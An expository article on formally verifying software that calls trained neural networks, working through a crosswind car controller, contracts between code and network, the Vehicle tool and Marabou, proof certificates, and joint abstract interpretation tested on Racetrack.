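# Verifying programs that call neural networks

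## What is being verified, and why is the network call the hard part?

Program verification means proving that software meets a stated requirement on every possible run, whereas testing checks only a sample of runs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a short factorial routine correct by proving a small fact about each instruction and then combining those facts. Program proofs still work this way, which suits code written by people because someone can state the purpose of each instruction.

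A growing amount of software passes a few numbers to a neural network, which was trained rather than written by hand, and acts on the numbers that come back. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a model of a medical device that gives a network the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and current drug concentration, then administers the dose of the antibiotic vancomycin that the network returns. Collision-avoidance software for aircraft, a standard example since the field began, passes a network the distance, angles and speeds of a nearby aircraft and receives one of five steering advisories. A bank's program may call a network before it grants a loan.

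In all of these, the requirement worth proving is a system property, meaning one that concerns the whole program, such as the drug concentration staying safe or the aircraft not colliding. The network has no such property by itself, because whether a dose is safe depends on the doses the patient has already had.

### A car in a crosswind

A much smaller program shows the difficulty. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, with some error, and a network uses the current and the previous reading to correct the sideways velocity. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, adapted the problem from one that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990 with a hand-written controller. As pseudocode:

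```
wind = 0;  position = 0
velocity = 0;  previous = 0
loop forever:
    wind     = wind + (any number from -1 to 1)
    position = position + velocity + wind
    reading  = position + (any number from -0.25 to 0.25)
    change   = network(reading, previous)
    velocity = velocity + change
    previous = reading
    assert -3 <= position <= 3
```

The lines for the wind, the position and the sensor error are a model of the world. Only the call and the two lines after it stand for the car's own software. "Any number" marks a choice that the software does not control: the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor errs by at most 0.25, but within those limits anything may happen. The system property is that the assertion holds on every pass through the loop, forever, for every sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors. There are infinitely many such sequences, so no amount of test driving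 settles the matter. (A proof settles it for the model. A real car has richer dynamics, and Daggitt and colleagues themselves call the example a toy.)

### The notions a proof needs

A precondition is a condition on the variables before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is a condition on them afterwards. Proving the code correct means showing that the postcondition holds at the end whenever the precondition held at the start. For example, if the position is between −3 and 3 before the line that computes `reading` runs, the reading is between −3.25 and 3.25 afterwards. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but produces a result that violates the postcondition, and one counterexample is enough to disprove correctness.

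An endless loop can't be checked pass by pass, so the proof needs a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The usual proof is by induction and has two parts. The first shows that the condition holds on first arrival, and the second shows that if it holds at the top, it still holds after one pass through the body. Most of the work is finding a condition that satisfies the second part. "The car is on the road" fails because a car at position 2.9 with a sideways velocity of 1 is on the road now but, if there is no wind, will be off it at 3.9 one step later. A usable invariant for this program must also constrain the velocity and the wind.

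Proofs about all runs use sets of values, which are usually too complicated to compute exactly. An over-approximation is a set that contains every value that can occur, and possibly others. During the first pass, the position lies between −1 and 1 and the reading between −1.25 and 1.25. Keeping these as two separate ranges over-approximates the set of possible pairs, because it allows position 1 with reading −1.25, which the limit on the sensor error rules out. If the enlarged set stays on the road, so does the car, but if it extends past the edge, the analysis is inconclusive, because the values past the edge may never occur.

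A contract is a precondition and a postcondition attached to a component: if the inputs satisfy the assumption, the outputs satisfy the guarantee. For the network in the car, the assumption is that both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The guarantee is

|change + 2 · reading − previous| < 1.25

The quantity 2 · reading − previous equals reading + (reading − previous), which is where the car will be next if it drifts as far in the next step as it did in the last. The network has to cancel that predicted position to within 1.25. If the previous reading was 0.5 and the current one is 1, the prediction is 1.5, and any change between −2.75 and −0.25 satisfies the contract. Daggitt and colleagues proved by induction that every controller that satisfies this contract keeps the car on the road.

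### Letting the call return anything

The crudest way to handle a call you can't analyse is to havoc it, which means letting it return any value of its type and proving the program correct for all of them. The network's actual output is one of those values, so havoc is sound: anything proved this way is true of the real program.

Havoc is also useless for verifying the crosswind car. If the car starts at rest on the centre line, the wind stays at 0, and the call returns 10, the velocity becomes 10. On the next pass the position becomes 10, which is 7 units beyond the edge. Because havoc allows the call to return 10, the proof fails at the second pass, however good the real network is.

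Knowing that the network's answers are small doesn't help much either. A network that always returns 0 satisfies any limit on size, but if the wind speed then rises by 1 at each step, the car's position goes 1, 3, 6. A useful assumption about this network must relate its answer to its inputs. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, by Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, reports the same problem with a driving program whose network chose from a short list of accelerations. With the call havocked, their analyser could not prove any starting position safe.

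### Why not simply read the network?

A neural network is also a program, and each of its operations is easy to follow on its own. Albarghouthi describes a network as a graph of arithmetic operations without loops. One typical node multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the products, and another replaces a negative result with 0.

The network call is hard to verify because the network's operations do not group into meaningful parts. Someone proving the car's loop correct can work line by line, because `position` is a distance and `velocity` is a speed, and they can say what should be true of each. A node in the middle of a network holds a weighted sum, with weights set by training. It has no function name, comment or unit that would help them guess a lemma about it, and there is usually no reason to think that a short lemma exists. Daggitt and colleagues identify this as the central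 obstacle in their 2026 paper, because it prevents the method used for the rest of the system from working on the network.

The size of the network adds to the difficulty. An argument like the one about the loop naturally belongs in a proof assistant, a program in which people build proofs interactively and have the machine check every step. Daggitt and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. *Vehicle* (2022), an earlier paper on the same car, used a controller network with over 20,000 nodes, though such an easy task needs far fewer.

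Another approach is to write the network as C code and run an ordinary software verifier on the whole program. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading tools on 912 tasks, from single activation functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11 percent of the tasks and a wrong one on 3 percent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The wrong verdicts are more worrying because people need to be able to trust a verifier when it gives an answer. The tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, so these limits may not be permanent.

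### What a neural network verifier does

Specialised tools do much better. A neural network verifier takes a network f, a condition P on its inputs, a condition Q on its outputs and a time limit. In the formulation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, it has to decide whether

for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

It returns "holds", or a counterexample, or no answer because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

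The car's guarantee relates the output to the inputs, so the second condition must mention both. Daggitt and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, and their software turns the guarantee into two searches. One looks for readings within the allowed range that make change + 2 · reading − previous at least 1.25, and the other for readings in that range that make it at most −1.25. If neither search has a solution, the network meets its contract for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in the range.

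Many of these tools reach such a conclusion through over-approximation. For example, a small network might have one input x, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. For x between −1 and 1, the output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier that tracks only ranges puts each hidden node between 0 and 1 and therefore the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove that bound. It then splits the input range at 0. On each half, one of the hidden nodes is always 0, so the output's computed range shrinks to between 0 and 1, which proves the claim. The best current tools use tighter bounds and look for counterexamples at the same time, but they still split the problem into pieces. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of hidden nodes like these. For the most common kinds of network and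 property, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, which is why the time limit is part of the input.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the range of problems these tools now attempt. The 3,618 problems in the July 2026 contest included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 13,000 parameters, and an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters. Tools earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for a wrong one.

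The heavy penalty makes sense because a "holds" answer is harder to check than a counterexample. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting "holds" means trusting the tool. It usually also means accepting an idealisation, since many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Manino and colleagues show that even the simple function x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic, decreases slightly at some points in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Such differences hardly matter when the network meets a contract by a wide margin, but they might when it only just meets it.

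Even a flawless "holds" concerns a single pass through the network. The verifier's input contains no wind, no loop and no road.

### Three ways to proceed

Giving the call a contract can connect the two kinds of reasoning. The proof about the loop then uses only the contract's guarantee, and a neural network verifier shows that the trained network satisfies it. If the engineers retrain the network, they repeat only the second part. However, the network must meet its contract exactly, and training does not ensure this. Daggitt and colleagues observe that networks often struggle to learn such a property from data alone. If the bound comes out at 1.3 instead of 1.25, the guarantee fails in one corner of the input range, or the only evidence is a test in which 99.9 percent of sampled readings were fine, the network has broken its contract. The proof about the loop then no longer applies as it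 stands, although the car may well be safe.

An analyser can also handle the network in place, by carrying sets of values around the loop and through the network. The possible positions limit the readings, the readings limit the network's outputs, and those outputs limit the next positions. This method needs no contract, but the analyser must handle both kinds of program at once, and its over-approximations feed into one another on every pass.

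The remaining option is to prove only what holds no matter what the network returns. For the car as written, this is very little. One can show that `previous` is within 0.25 of the true position at the end of every pass, but this does not prove that the car stays on the road. One can prove more when the programmer adds ordinary code around the call, such as a test that replaces any answer outside the guarantee with previous − 2 · reading.

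## How is the proof split between the code and the network?

The crosswind car's contract is in metres, but its network works on numbers between 0 and 1, so a complete proof has to cover the code, the network and the conversion between them. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues write such a program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The letter s stands for the ordinary code and its model of the world, with a gap where the call goes. The function e turns the program's quantities into a vector, f is the trained network, and u turns the network's output back into a quantity the program can use. The proof then consists of three statements:

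- Code proof: for every function h, if h satisfies the contract, then s(h) has the system property.
- Interface proof: for every network g, if g has a certain property stated over vectors, then u ∘ g ∘ e satisfies the contract.
- Network proof: the trained network f has that vector property.

The network proof establishes the vector property for f. The interface proof shows that u ∘ f ∘ e therefore satisfies the contract. Substituting this function for h in the code proof gives the system property for the program that actually runs.

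The code proof covers every function h that satisfies the contract, even though only one network will run. This is deliberate, because the proof can then rely only on the contract, and the network's weights never appear in it. The proof treats the call as a restricted havoc, which may return any value the guarantee allows. The same proof covers a hand-written formula or a lookup table, and it can be finished before any network is trained.

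The code proof covers every function that satisfies the contract, so it holds trivially if no function does. For example, no function can satisfy a contract that requires an answer both above 1 and below −1. The network proof then fails, so no false theorem results, provided that the verifier gives correct answers.

Retraining affects only the network proof, but if the engineers also rescale the inputs, they must redo the interface proof. If they fit a less accurate sensor, the contract may have to change, along with all three proofs. The first *Vehicle* paper, from 2022, gives retraining as a reason to keep the network out of the proof assistant, because networks are regularly trained further as new data arrive and a second copy inside a proof would soon be out of date.

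### The crosswind car, step by step

The car's proof needs a loop invariant that limits the velocity and the wind as well as the position. The following three conditions, taken together, work:

|position| < 3

|previous − position| ≤ 0.25

|position + velocity + wind| < 2

The sum in the last condition gives the car's position after the next pass if the wind does not shift. All four variables start at 0, so the invariant holds when execution first reaches the loop.

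Now suppose it holds at the top of some later pass. The wind shifts by at most 1, so the new position is less than 2 + 1 = 3 from the centre line, and the assertion holds. The new reading is within 0.25 of the new position, which makes it smaller than 3.25 in size. The previous reading was within 0.25 of the old position, so it is smaller than 3.25 too. Both readings therefore satisfy the contract's assumption, and the network's answer satisfies the guarantee:

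|change + 2 · reading − previous| < 1.25

It remains to show that the last condition of the invariant holds again at the end of the pass. Write p₀ and p₁ for the old and new positions, v₀ for the old velocity and w₁ for the new wind speed. The new velocity is v₀ + change, so the sum to limit is

p₁ + v₀ + change + w₁

The car moved according to p₁ = p₀ + v₀ + w₁, which means that v₀ + w₁ = p₁ − p₀. Substituting this turns the sum into

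2p₁ − p₀ + change

The network receives readings instead of positions. If the sensor errors are d₀ and d₁, then p₀ = previous − d₀ and p₁ = reading − d₁, and the sum becomes

(change + 2 · reading − previous) − 2d₁ + d₀

The guarantee keeps the part in brackets below 1.25. The three error terms add at most 0.25 each, or 0.75 together. The total is below 2, so the invariant holds at the start of the next pass, and by induction the car never leaves the road.

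The number 1.25 comes from the same sum. Sensor errors can put the next position off by 0.75 and the wind by 1, so a controller that always returned exactly previous − 2 · reading would keep the car within 1.75 of the centre line. The road's edge is at 3, which leaves 1.25 for the network's deviation from that formula. The contract allows the network all of this, so the calculation no longer covers a network that exceeds the limit even slightly.

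The substitution also explains how the car can cope with a wind it doesn't measure. Only the sum of the velocity and the wind matters, and the difference between two positions gives that sum. The model lets the wind speed reach 100 as long as the car's own sideways velocity is close to −100. No real car could do this, and the 2022 paper presents it as a simplification.

A contract like this one may be strong enough to prove one property of the system but too weak to prove another. Imandra, the company behind the theorem prover of the same name, gives two results for the original hand-written controller. The first is that the car stays within 3 units of the centre line, and the second concerns a wind that stays constant for at least four sampling intervals. The network's contract could not show that the car settles on the centre line in such a wind, because even with a perfect sensor it allows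 the next position to be anywhere within 1.25 units of the line.

### The embedding gap

The network in this example expects each reading on a scale from 0 to 1. The program therefore converts a reading r, between −4 and 4 metres, to (r + 4) / 8, so that 3.25 becomes 0.90625 and −3.25 becomes 0.09375. The output needs no conversion. If x₀ and x₁ are the scaled current and previous readings and y is the output, the guarantee becomes

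2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25

*Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) shows Marabou's two searches in this form. One looks for readings in the allowed range that make the middle expression at most 2.75, and the other looks for readings that make it at least 5.25.

The algebra is short, but its result is no longer recognisably about a car. An engineer could check 3.25 metres against the sensor's data sheet, but could easily overlook a wrong digit in 0.90625. Omitting the conversion would be worse, because a search over inputs from −3.25 to 3.25 might well return "holds" even though it mostly covered inputs the network never receives and compared the output with the wrong quantities.

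Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for this step. Neural network verifiers can't close the gap because they can't reason about arbitrary conversion code or non-continuous data. A person working in a proof assistant can't easily close it either, because the vector property may involve tens of thousands of inputs with no individual meaning.

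Cordeiro and colleagues give a small example of the trouble with discrete data. A program encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1 before it calls a network. An exact specification would require the input to equal 0 or 1, but each either/or condition like this makes verification take much more computation. The usual shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. This is sound because the range includes both real cases, but the verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to either answer.

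The gap grows when people write the requirement separately for each tool. Training software needs a numerical objective, the verifier needs inequalities over vectors, and the proof assistant needs a logical statement. People usually write all three by hand and judge informally that they agree. Cordeiro and colleagues report mismatches in published work between what people trained for and what they verified, even for simple properties. Such errors are hard to find in long specifications. In VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, a one-line requirement on an image classifier takes a couple of thousand lines.

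### One specification for three tools

The tool Vehicle, which both papers are named after, replaces these versions with a single specification. For the car, the specification is about twenty lines long and gives the network's type (two real numbers in, one out), the scaling function, the allowed range of readings and the guarantee, all in metres. The network's weights stay in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks. Vehicle's compiler then produces a version of the specification for each tool.

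To verify the network, Vehicle rewrites the contract in terms of the network's own inputs and outputs, as in the algebra above, and runs Marabou on the resulting searches. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. The compiler rejects contracts that Marabou cannot handle, such as those that multiply two unknowns together, and reports which part of the specification caused the problem.

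For training, the compiler turns the same contract into a penalty that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. For example, when the predicted position is 1.5, a network that returns 0 exceeds the limit of 1.25 by 0.25. In one of Vehicle's translations, the penalty is essentially that excess. Training software then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, which makes a successful network proof more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

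For the code proof, the compiler exports the contract as a statement that a proof assistant can use. This statement treats the network as an unknown function with the right type. The real network is hard to load, both because of its size and because it may use operations that the proof assistant can't represent. Daggitt and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that earlier attempts to represent trained networks in proof assistants supported three kinds of operation, while the training library PyTorch has about 3,500.

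The proof assistant has to confirm that the network on disk is still the one that Marabou checked. Repeating the verification each time would be impractical, since people recheck a proof several times a minute while working on it. Vehicle therefore stores the result with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proof should fail.

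By 2026 the exporter supported four proof assistants, and Daggitt and colleagues had proved the car safe in each. How well the safeguard works varies, according to their paper and the Vehicle manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (an ITP, or interactive theorem prover, is a proof assistant).

| Proof assistant | How the contract enters the proof | Does the assistant notice a changed network file? |
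|---|---|---|
| Agda | A macro calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result | Yes, but it can miss a change within one session |
| Rocq | As an axiom, or as a lemma confirmed through Vehicle | Only with the lemma |
| Isabelle/HOL | As an explicit assumption of a block of theory | No |
| Imandra | As an axiom about an unknown function | No |

Adding each proof assistant took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with 60,000 for the links to training and verification. There is less choice of solver. Vehicle now writes its queries in version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB language, but the 2026 case studies all use Marabou. Solvers for nonlinear contracts exist, but they do not yet accept VNN-LIB 2.0.

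### A harder interface

The physics of the vancomycin device is less convenient for the interface proof. The system property is that the drug concentration never exceeds a limit, which is 30 in the published example. After each dose, the concentration rises, peaks and then decays. With the example's parameters, it peaks about 0.25 time units after the dose, and the next dose follows after 2 time units.

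Because of this spacing, the concentration left from earlier doses is already falling whenever the device gives a new one. The total can therefore never exceed the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose. The contract used by Daggitt and colleagues requires the network to keep that sum at or below 30. A dose's peak is about 0.0415 times its size, so at a concentration of 20 the network may give up to about 241 units. The code proof uses induction over doses, just as the car proof used induction over passes through the loop, but it also needs calculus to locate the peak.

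The factor 0.0415 comes from exponentials, which Marabou can't handle. The specification therefore uses fractions slightly above and below the exact values, and the proof assistant Rocq proves that each fraction is on the correct side of its exact value. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. To show that some network can satisfy the contract, the researchers trained one with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes. Marabou verified it only for patients aged 18 to 89 with weights from 50 to 100.

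Marabou's limited support for strict inequalities required another change. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the condition for concentrations within 1 percent of the limit requires only that the dose be above 0 and below 0.001. Taken literally, this lets the device give a tiny dose when the concentration is exactly 30, and the peak then exceeds the limit by up to 0.00004. The excess is about one part in a million, too small to matter to a patient. But the example was designed to be exact, and the printed conditions imply the contract only approximately.

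### Other ways to join the two sides

In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) names the general goal after proof-carrying code, an almost three-decade-old term for programs that come with checkable evidence of their correctness. The neuro-symbolic version is a program of the form s(u ∘ f ∘ e) together with the code, interface and network proofs. Her example is a car closing on the car ahead at speed v. Braking at rate B, it needs a distance of v² / 2B to match the other car's speed. If the gap is larger than this, a network that always brakes at a rate of at least B prevents a collision. The example uses the notation of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion.

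Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer had already combined KeYmaera X with a neural network verifier, and their results also hold for unlimited time. But they joined the code proof and the network proof by an argument on paper, so no program checked that the property proved in one was the property assumed in the other. Daggitt and colleagues knew of no other attempt to verify a neural control system in this modular way. Teuber has since joined them to build the export to Isabelle/HOL.

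CAISAR sends one specification to many neural network verifiers, whereas Vehicle depends mainly on Marabou. Its specification language derives from that of Why3, a program verification platform, and it can handle contracts that involve several networks. But Daggitt and colleagues point out that CAISAR does not export to proof assistants, so a user who wants to prove something about the surrounding system has to connect its results to a proof assistant separately.

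Some systems can be verified without a proof assistant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start from a proposed invariant and check automatically that one step of the system preserves it. They split the check using an intermediate condition called a bridge, which serves as a contract. A neural network verifier checks that the invariant and the network together imply the bridge, and a general-purpose solver checks that the bridge and the environment together imply the invariant at the next step.

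In experiments, a solver given the network and the environment as one formula timed out after an hour on every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. With the split, the check took seconds on networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. These times don't include finding the invariant, which someone still has to propose.

### What has to be trusted

The car's theorem depends on the proof assistant's checks, Marabou's answer, Vehicle's translation of the contract in both directions, and the match between the network file and the deployed network, including its rounded arithmetic. It also assumes that the model of the wind and the sensor is accurate, as a proof about a hand-written controller would.

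In the 2025 paper, Vehicle's developers Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report machine-checked proofs that its translations for training and for verification preserve the meaning of a specification. They had no such proof for the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper adds a pen-and-paper argument for one stage of the export, assuming that several other parts of the compiler are correct. The developers consider the remaining risk low because Vehicle's language is so small.

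Their appendix suggests that the risk is still real. It prints the file that Vehicle generated for the car in each proof assistant. In the Agda and Imandra versions, the scaling function adds 4 to a reading and then divides by 8. The Rocq version, as printed, lacks the brackets around the addition, so by the usual rules of precedence it adds 4/8 to the reading, and 3.25 becomes 3.75 instead of 0.90625. This may be a mistake made in preparing the appendix. If the actual file is the same, the Rocq axiom concerns inputs that Marabou never checked, and Rocq cannot detect the difference.

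How the contract enters the proof also affects how much damage an error can do. If a faulty verifier approved a contract that no function can satisfy, stating it as an axiom would introduce a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. Isabelle/HOL limits the harm by making the contract an assumption of one block of theory, so it can't affect theorems elsewhere.

Another, more mundane weakness is that Vehicle loads the network file repeatedly during verification and, according to its manual page *Verifying a specification*, does not detect changes made to the file between loads.

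### Certificates for the network proof

Marabou is the largest item on this list that researchers know how to remove. Komendantskaya argues that verifying a mature verifier is close to infeasible because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. The alternative is to have the verifier produce a certificate with each "holds" answer, recording its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it.

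The small network from the previous section, whose output equals the absolute value of its input, shows what a certificate contains. Suppose the claim is that for inputs x between −1 and 1 the output y never reaches 1.5. The verifier splits the range at 0. On the half where x is at least 0, the output equals x, and a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these:

y − x ≤ 0

x ≤ 1

−y ≤ −1.5

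Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so this half contains no counterexample. The other half works the same way with −x in place of x. In general, getting a contradiction may require multiplying the lines by non-negative numbers before adding them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. The certificate consists of the splits and the multipliers for each piece. Finding them may take hours, but checking them requires only arithmetic and a test that the pieces cover the whole range.

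Omri Isac and others added certificates of this kind to Marabou. Their checker was simpler than Marabou, but it was written in C++ with floating-point numbers and had not been proved correct. Remi Desmartin and others then wrote a checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, and proved it correct in Imandra too. Komendantskaya describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Exact arithmetic makes it slower, which matters because the certificates can be large.

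Recent work has mostly tried to make certificates smaller and more widely usable. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove facts that the verifier derived but did not need. Their best method cut proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends certificates to verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. One part of the certificate proves the property for the simpler network, and another proves that the simpler network over-approximates the original. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a certificate format that uses exact fractions and that any solver could produce.

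Vehicle does not yet use any of this. In the 2026 paper, the proof assistants still accept the network proof without checking it, although the paper says certificates should be easy to add. In Isabelle/HOL, for instance, a checked certificate could discharge the assumption about the network, and everything proved from that assumption would then hold for the real network. Certificates would not change the interface, so a checker could confirm that Marabou's answer is correct for the query it received, but not that Vehicle sent the right query.

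Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) show in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* that part of a verifier can be verified in advance. The verifier is VERAPAK, which repeatedly cuts the input region into smaller boxes and passes them to other solvers. They modelled the cutting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it terminates and that the boxes lose none of the original region. They assumed only that each solver returns an answer its contract allows, as this section does for networks. The proof covers every run of the modelled procedure, whereas a certificate covers one result. However, the model uses exact arithmetic, and VERAPAK itself is written in Python, which the researchers could only test against the model.

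## Can one tool analyse the code and the network together?

If the code and the network are verified separately, someone has to write a contract between them. A tool that tracked the program's values through the network and back into the code could instead compute which inputs reach the network and which outputs it returns. Christakis and colleagues built such a tool in 2021 by connecting an analyser for C programs to an analyser for neural networks. Other researchers translate the network into C so that an ordinary software verifier can check the code and the network as a single program.

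### Running a program on sets

The 2021 tool uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on over-approximations of sets of values instead of single values. If `speed` is between 0 and 2 before the line `speed = speed + 1`, the tool records 1 to 3 afterwards. When it can't determine whether an `if` condition is true, it analyses both branches and merges the results into one set that covers both.

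At a loop, the analyser goes through the body repeatedly, adding newly reachable values until a pass adds nothing. The resulting set, called a fixpoint, contains every value the variables can have at the top of the loop. It is therefore an invariant, and the analyser finds it without anyone having to propose it. If the sets keep growing, the analyser enlarges them in jumps so that the process ends. This step, called widening, makes the result less precise.

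An analyser stores sets of possible values in a form called its abstract domain, which determines how much it can record. The simplest domain keeps one range per variable. Polyhedra can also relate variables to each other, as in x + y ≤ 3.

An analyser needs a rule for every kind of statement. Ordinary tools have no rule for a neural network, so they can only havoc the call, which means assuming it could return any value.

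### The rule for a network call

Suppose a driving program is about to call its network. The analyser has recorded that the position is between 3 and 5, the speed is 1 or 2, the step counter is 4, and `acceleration` still holds 0 from the previous step. The network takes the position and the speed and returns a new acceleration. The rule of Christakis and colleagues has five steps:

1. Project the recorded state onto the network's inputs. This keeps the position and speed and drops the step counter.
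2. Convert the result into the form that the network analyser uses, including any scaling.
3. Run the network analyser, which returns a set containing every answer the network can give on those inputs.
4. Convert that set back into the program analyser's form.
5. Forget the old value of `acceleration` in the original state, and intersect the state with the converted answers.

Write d for the recorded state, o for the variable that receives the answer, i₁ to iₙ for the inputs and N for the network analyser. The new state is then

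forget(d, o) ∩ convert⁻¹(N(convert(project(d, i₁, …, iₙ))))

If the network analyser finds that only accelerations 1 and 7 are possible, the program analyser continues with position between 3 and 5, speed 1 or 2, the counter at 4, and `acceleration` equal to 1 or 7. Without step 3, the procedure is the same as havoc, because it removes the old value of `acceleration` and puts nothing in its place.

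The steps may enlarge the set but never drop a value that can occur, so the combined analysis is sound as long as the network analyser is. That analyser can use any sound method that turns a set of inputs into a set of outputs, not just abstract interpretation.

In effect, the rule infers a contract at each call. The set after the first step is the assumption, and the set after the fourth is the guarantee. But this contract applies only to the states the analyser has recorded at that point. The contract for the crosswind car has to hold for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, but a joint analysis of the first pass would cover only current readings between −1.25 and 1.25 with a previous reading of exactly 0. On the next pass the range is different, and the analyser computes a new contract.

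### How the conversions lose precision

Converting the network analyser's answers back into a form the program analyser can store may make them too imprecise to be useful. If the network analyser returns the set {1, 7} and the program analyser can store only one range per variable, it has to record 1 to 7. With eight possible moves numbered from 0 to 7, that range includes five moves the network never makes and rules out only move 0. Christakis and colleagues found single ranges too coarse to prove their driving programs safe, so they switched to a domain called Boxes, which can store combinations of ranges such as "1 or 7".

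The surrounding code caused a similar problem. Their program looks up obstacles in arrays that it fills once at the start, and an ordinary analyser often merges all the entries of an array into one set. In their small example, the array is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and the index is between 0 and 6, so the program can read at most 8, but merging the entries allows 13. They solved this with the same five-step rule. A small specialised analyser receives the possible indices, looks up each entry and returns the values. Converting these to a range gives 0 to 8, which proves that the program never reads 13.

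The crosswind car shows a loss that Boxes would not prevent. Suppose its network is perfect and always returns previous − 2 · reading. During the first pass, the reading is between −1.25 and 1.25 and the previous reading is 0, so the network's answer is between −2.5 and 2.5, and so is the new velocity. During the second pass, the wind is between −2 and 2. Adding the ranges for the old position, the velocity and the wind gives a new position between −5.5 and 5.5, a range that extends far past the edge of the road at 3.

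The real car stays within 1.5 units of the centre line on that pass. The network steers against the first gust by roughly the amount needed to correct for it, so the car's second position is the new wind shift minus twice the first sensor error. The ranges have lost this connection between the push and the correction, but the contract in the split proof keeps it by limiting the combination change + 2 · reading − previous. The five-step rule also allows the network analysis to return such a relation, provided both analysers can express it.

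### The Racetrack experiments

Christakis and colleagues tested their tool on Racetrack, a standard problem in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal without hitting an obstacle. The program is about 400 lines of C. At each step it calls a network that has 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 nodes in each hidden layer, then moves the vehicle using the acceleration the network selects. The inputs include the position, the velocity, and the distances to the goal and to obstacles. The system property is that the vehicle reaches the goal within 50 steps without crashing.

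To make the task harder, the researchers let the program ignore the network and set the acceleration to zero at any step, except within 3 cells of an obstacle. With two possibilities at each of 50 steps, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ runs from a single starting cell, or about a thousand trillion, which is far too many to try one by one.

The code analyser was Crab, which works on compiled C programs. When Crab assumed the network could return any value, it proved nothing, even with its most precise domains. With the network analyser DeepSymbol connected, Crab proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from 216, 455 and 499 starting cells on three maps. The paper doesn't state how many free cells each map has, but counting them on the printed maps gives about 230, 550 and 690, so the proofs cover roughly 93, 83 and 72 percent of the possible starts.

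The tool could not prove that the vehicle reaches the goal from the remaining cells, and for nearly all of them it could not rule out a crash either. The vehicle may hit something, or the sets may have grown to include positions it never reaches, and the published maps don't distinguish the two. Replacing DeepSymbol with another network analyser, Eran, changed the counts only slightly, to 214, 459 and 485. The choice of analyser therefore matters little for this version of the program, though both analysers could be too coarse in the same places.

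The 26 variants also differ in how well the researchers trained the network and in how much randomness the program adds. Poorer networks gave fewer proofs. The results also fell sharply when the program could choose any acceleration with a confidence above 0.25, instead of always taking the one with the highest confidence. On the second map, DeepSymbol's count fell from 455 to 109 and Eran's from 459 to 131, even though this version no longer ignored the network at random. A lower threshold gives the vehicle more freedom, but loose bounds also hurt here, because an upper bound on a confidence that is slightly too high can make the analyser follow a move that the program would never make.

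With well-trained networks and DeepSymbol, each starting cell took 12 to 19 minutes on average. With the cells run in parallel on a 48-core machine, a whole map took between 1 hour 20 minutes and 3 hours 53 minutes.

### Code that looks ahead

Some variants put a guard around the network. Before the program applies an acceleration, it simulates the vehicle following the network for one or three more steps. If the simulated vehicle crashes, the program reverses the acceleration. The guard makes the vehicle safer but adds network calls and branches to every step.

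The researchers tested the guard on the smallest map with a moderately trained network, since a good network would benefit less. With the guard, they could prove that some starting cells were safe that they could not verify without it. They could prove a few cells safe with one step of lookahead but not with three, because the more complicated code made the analysis less precise.

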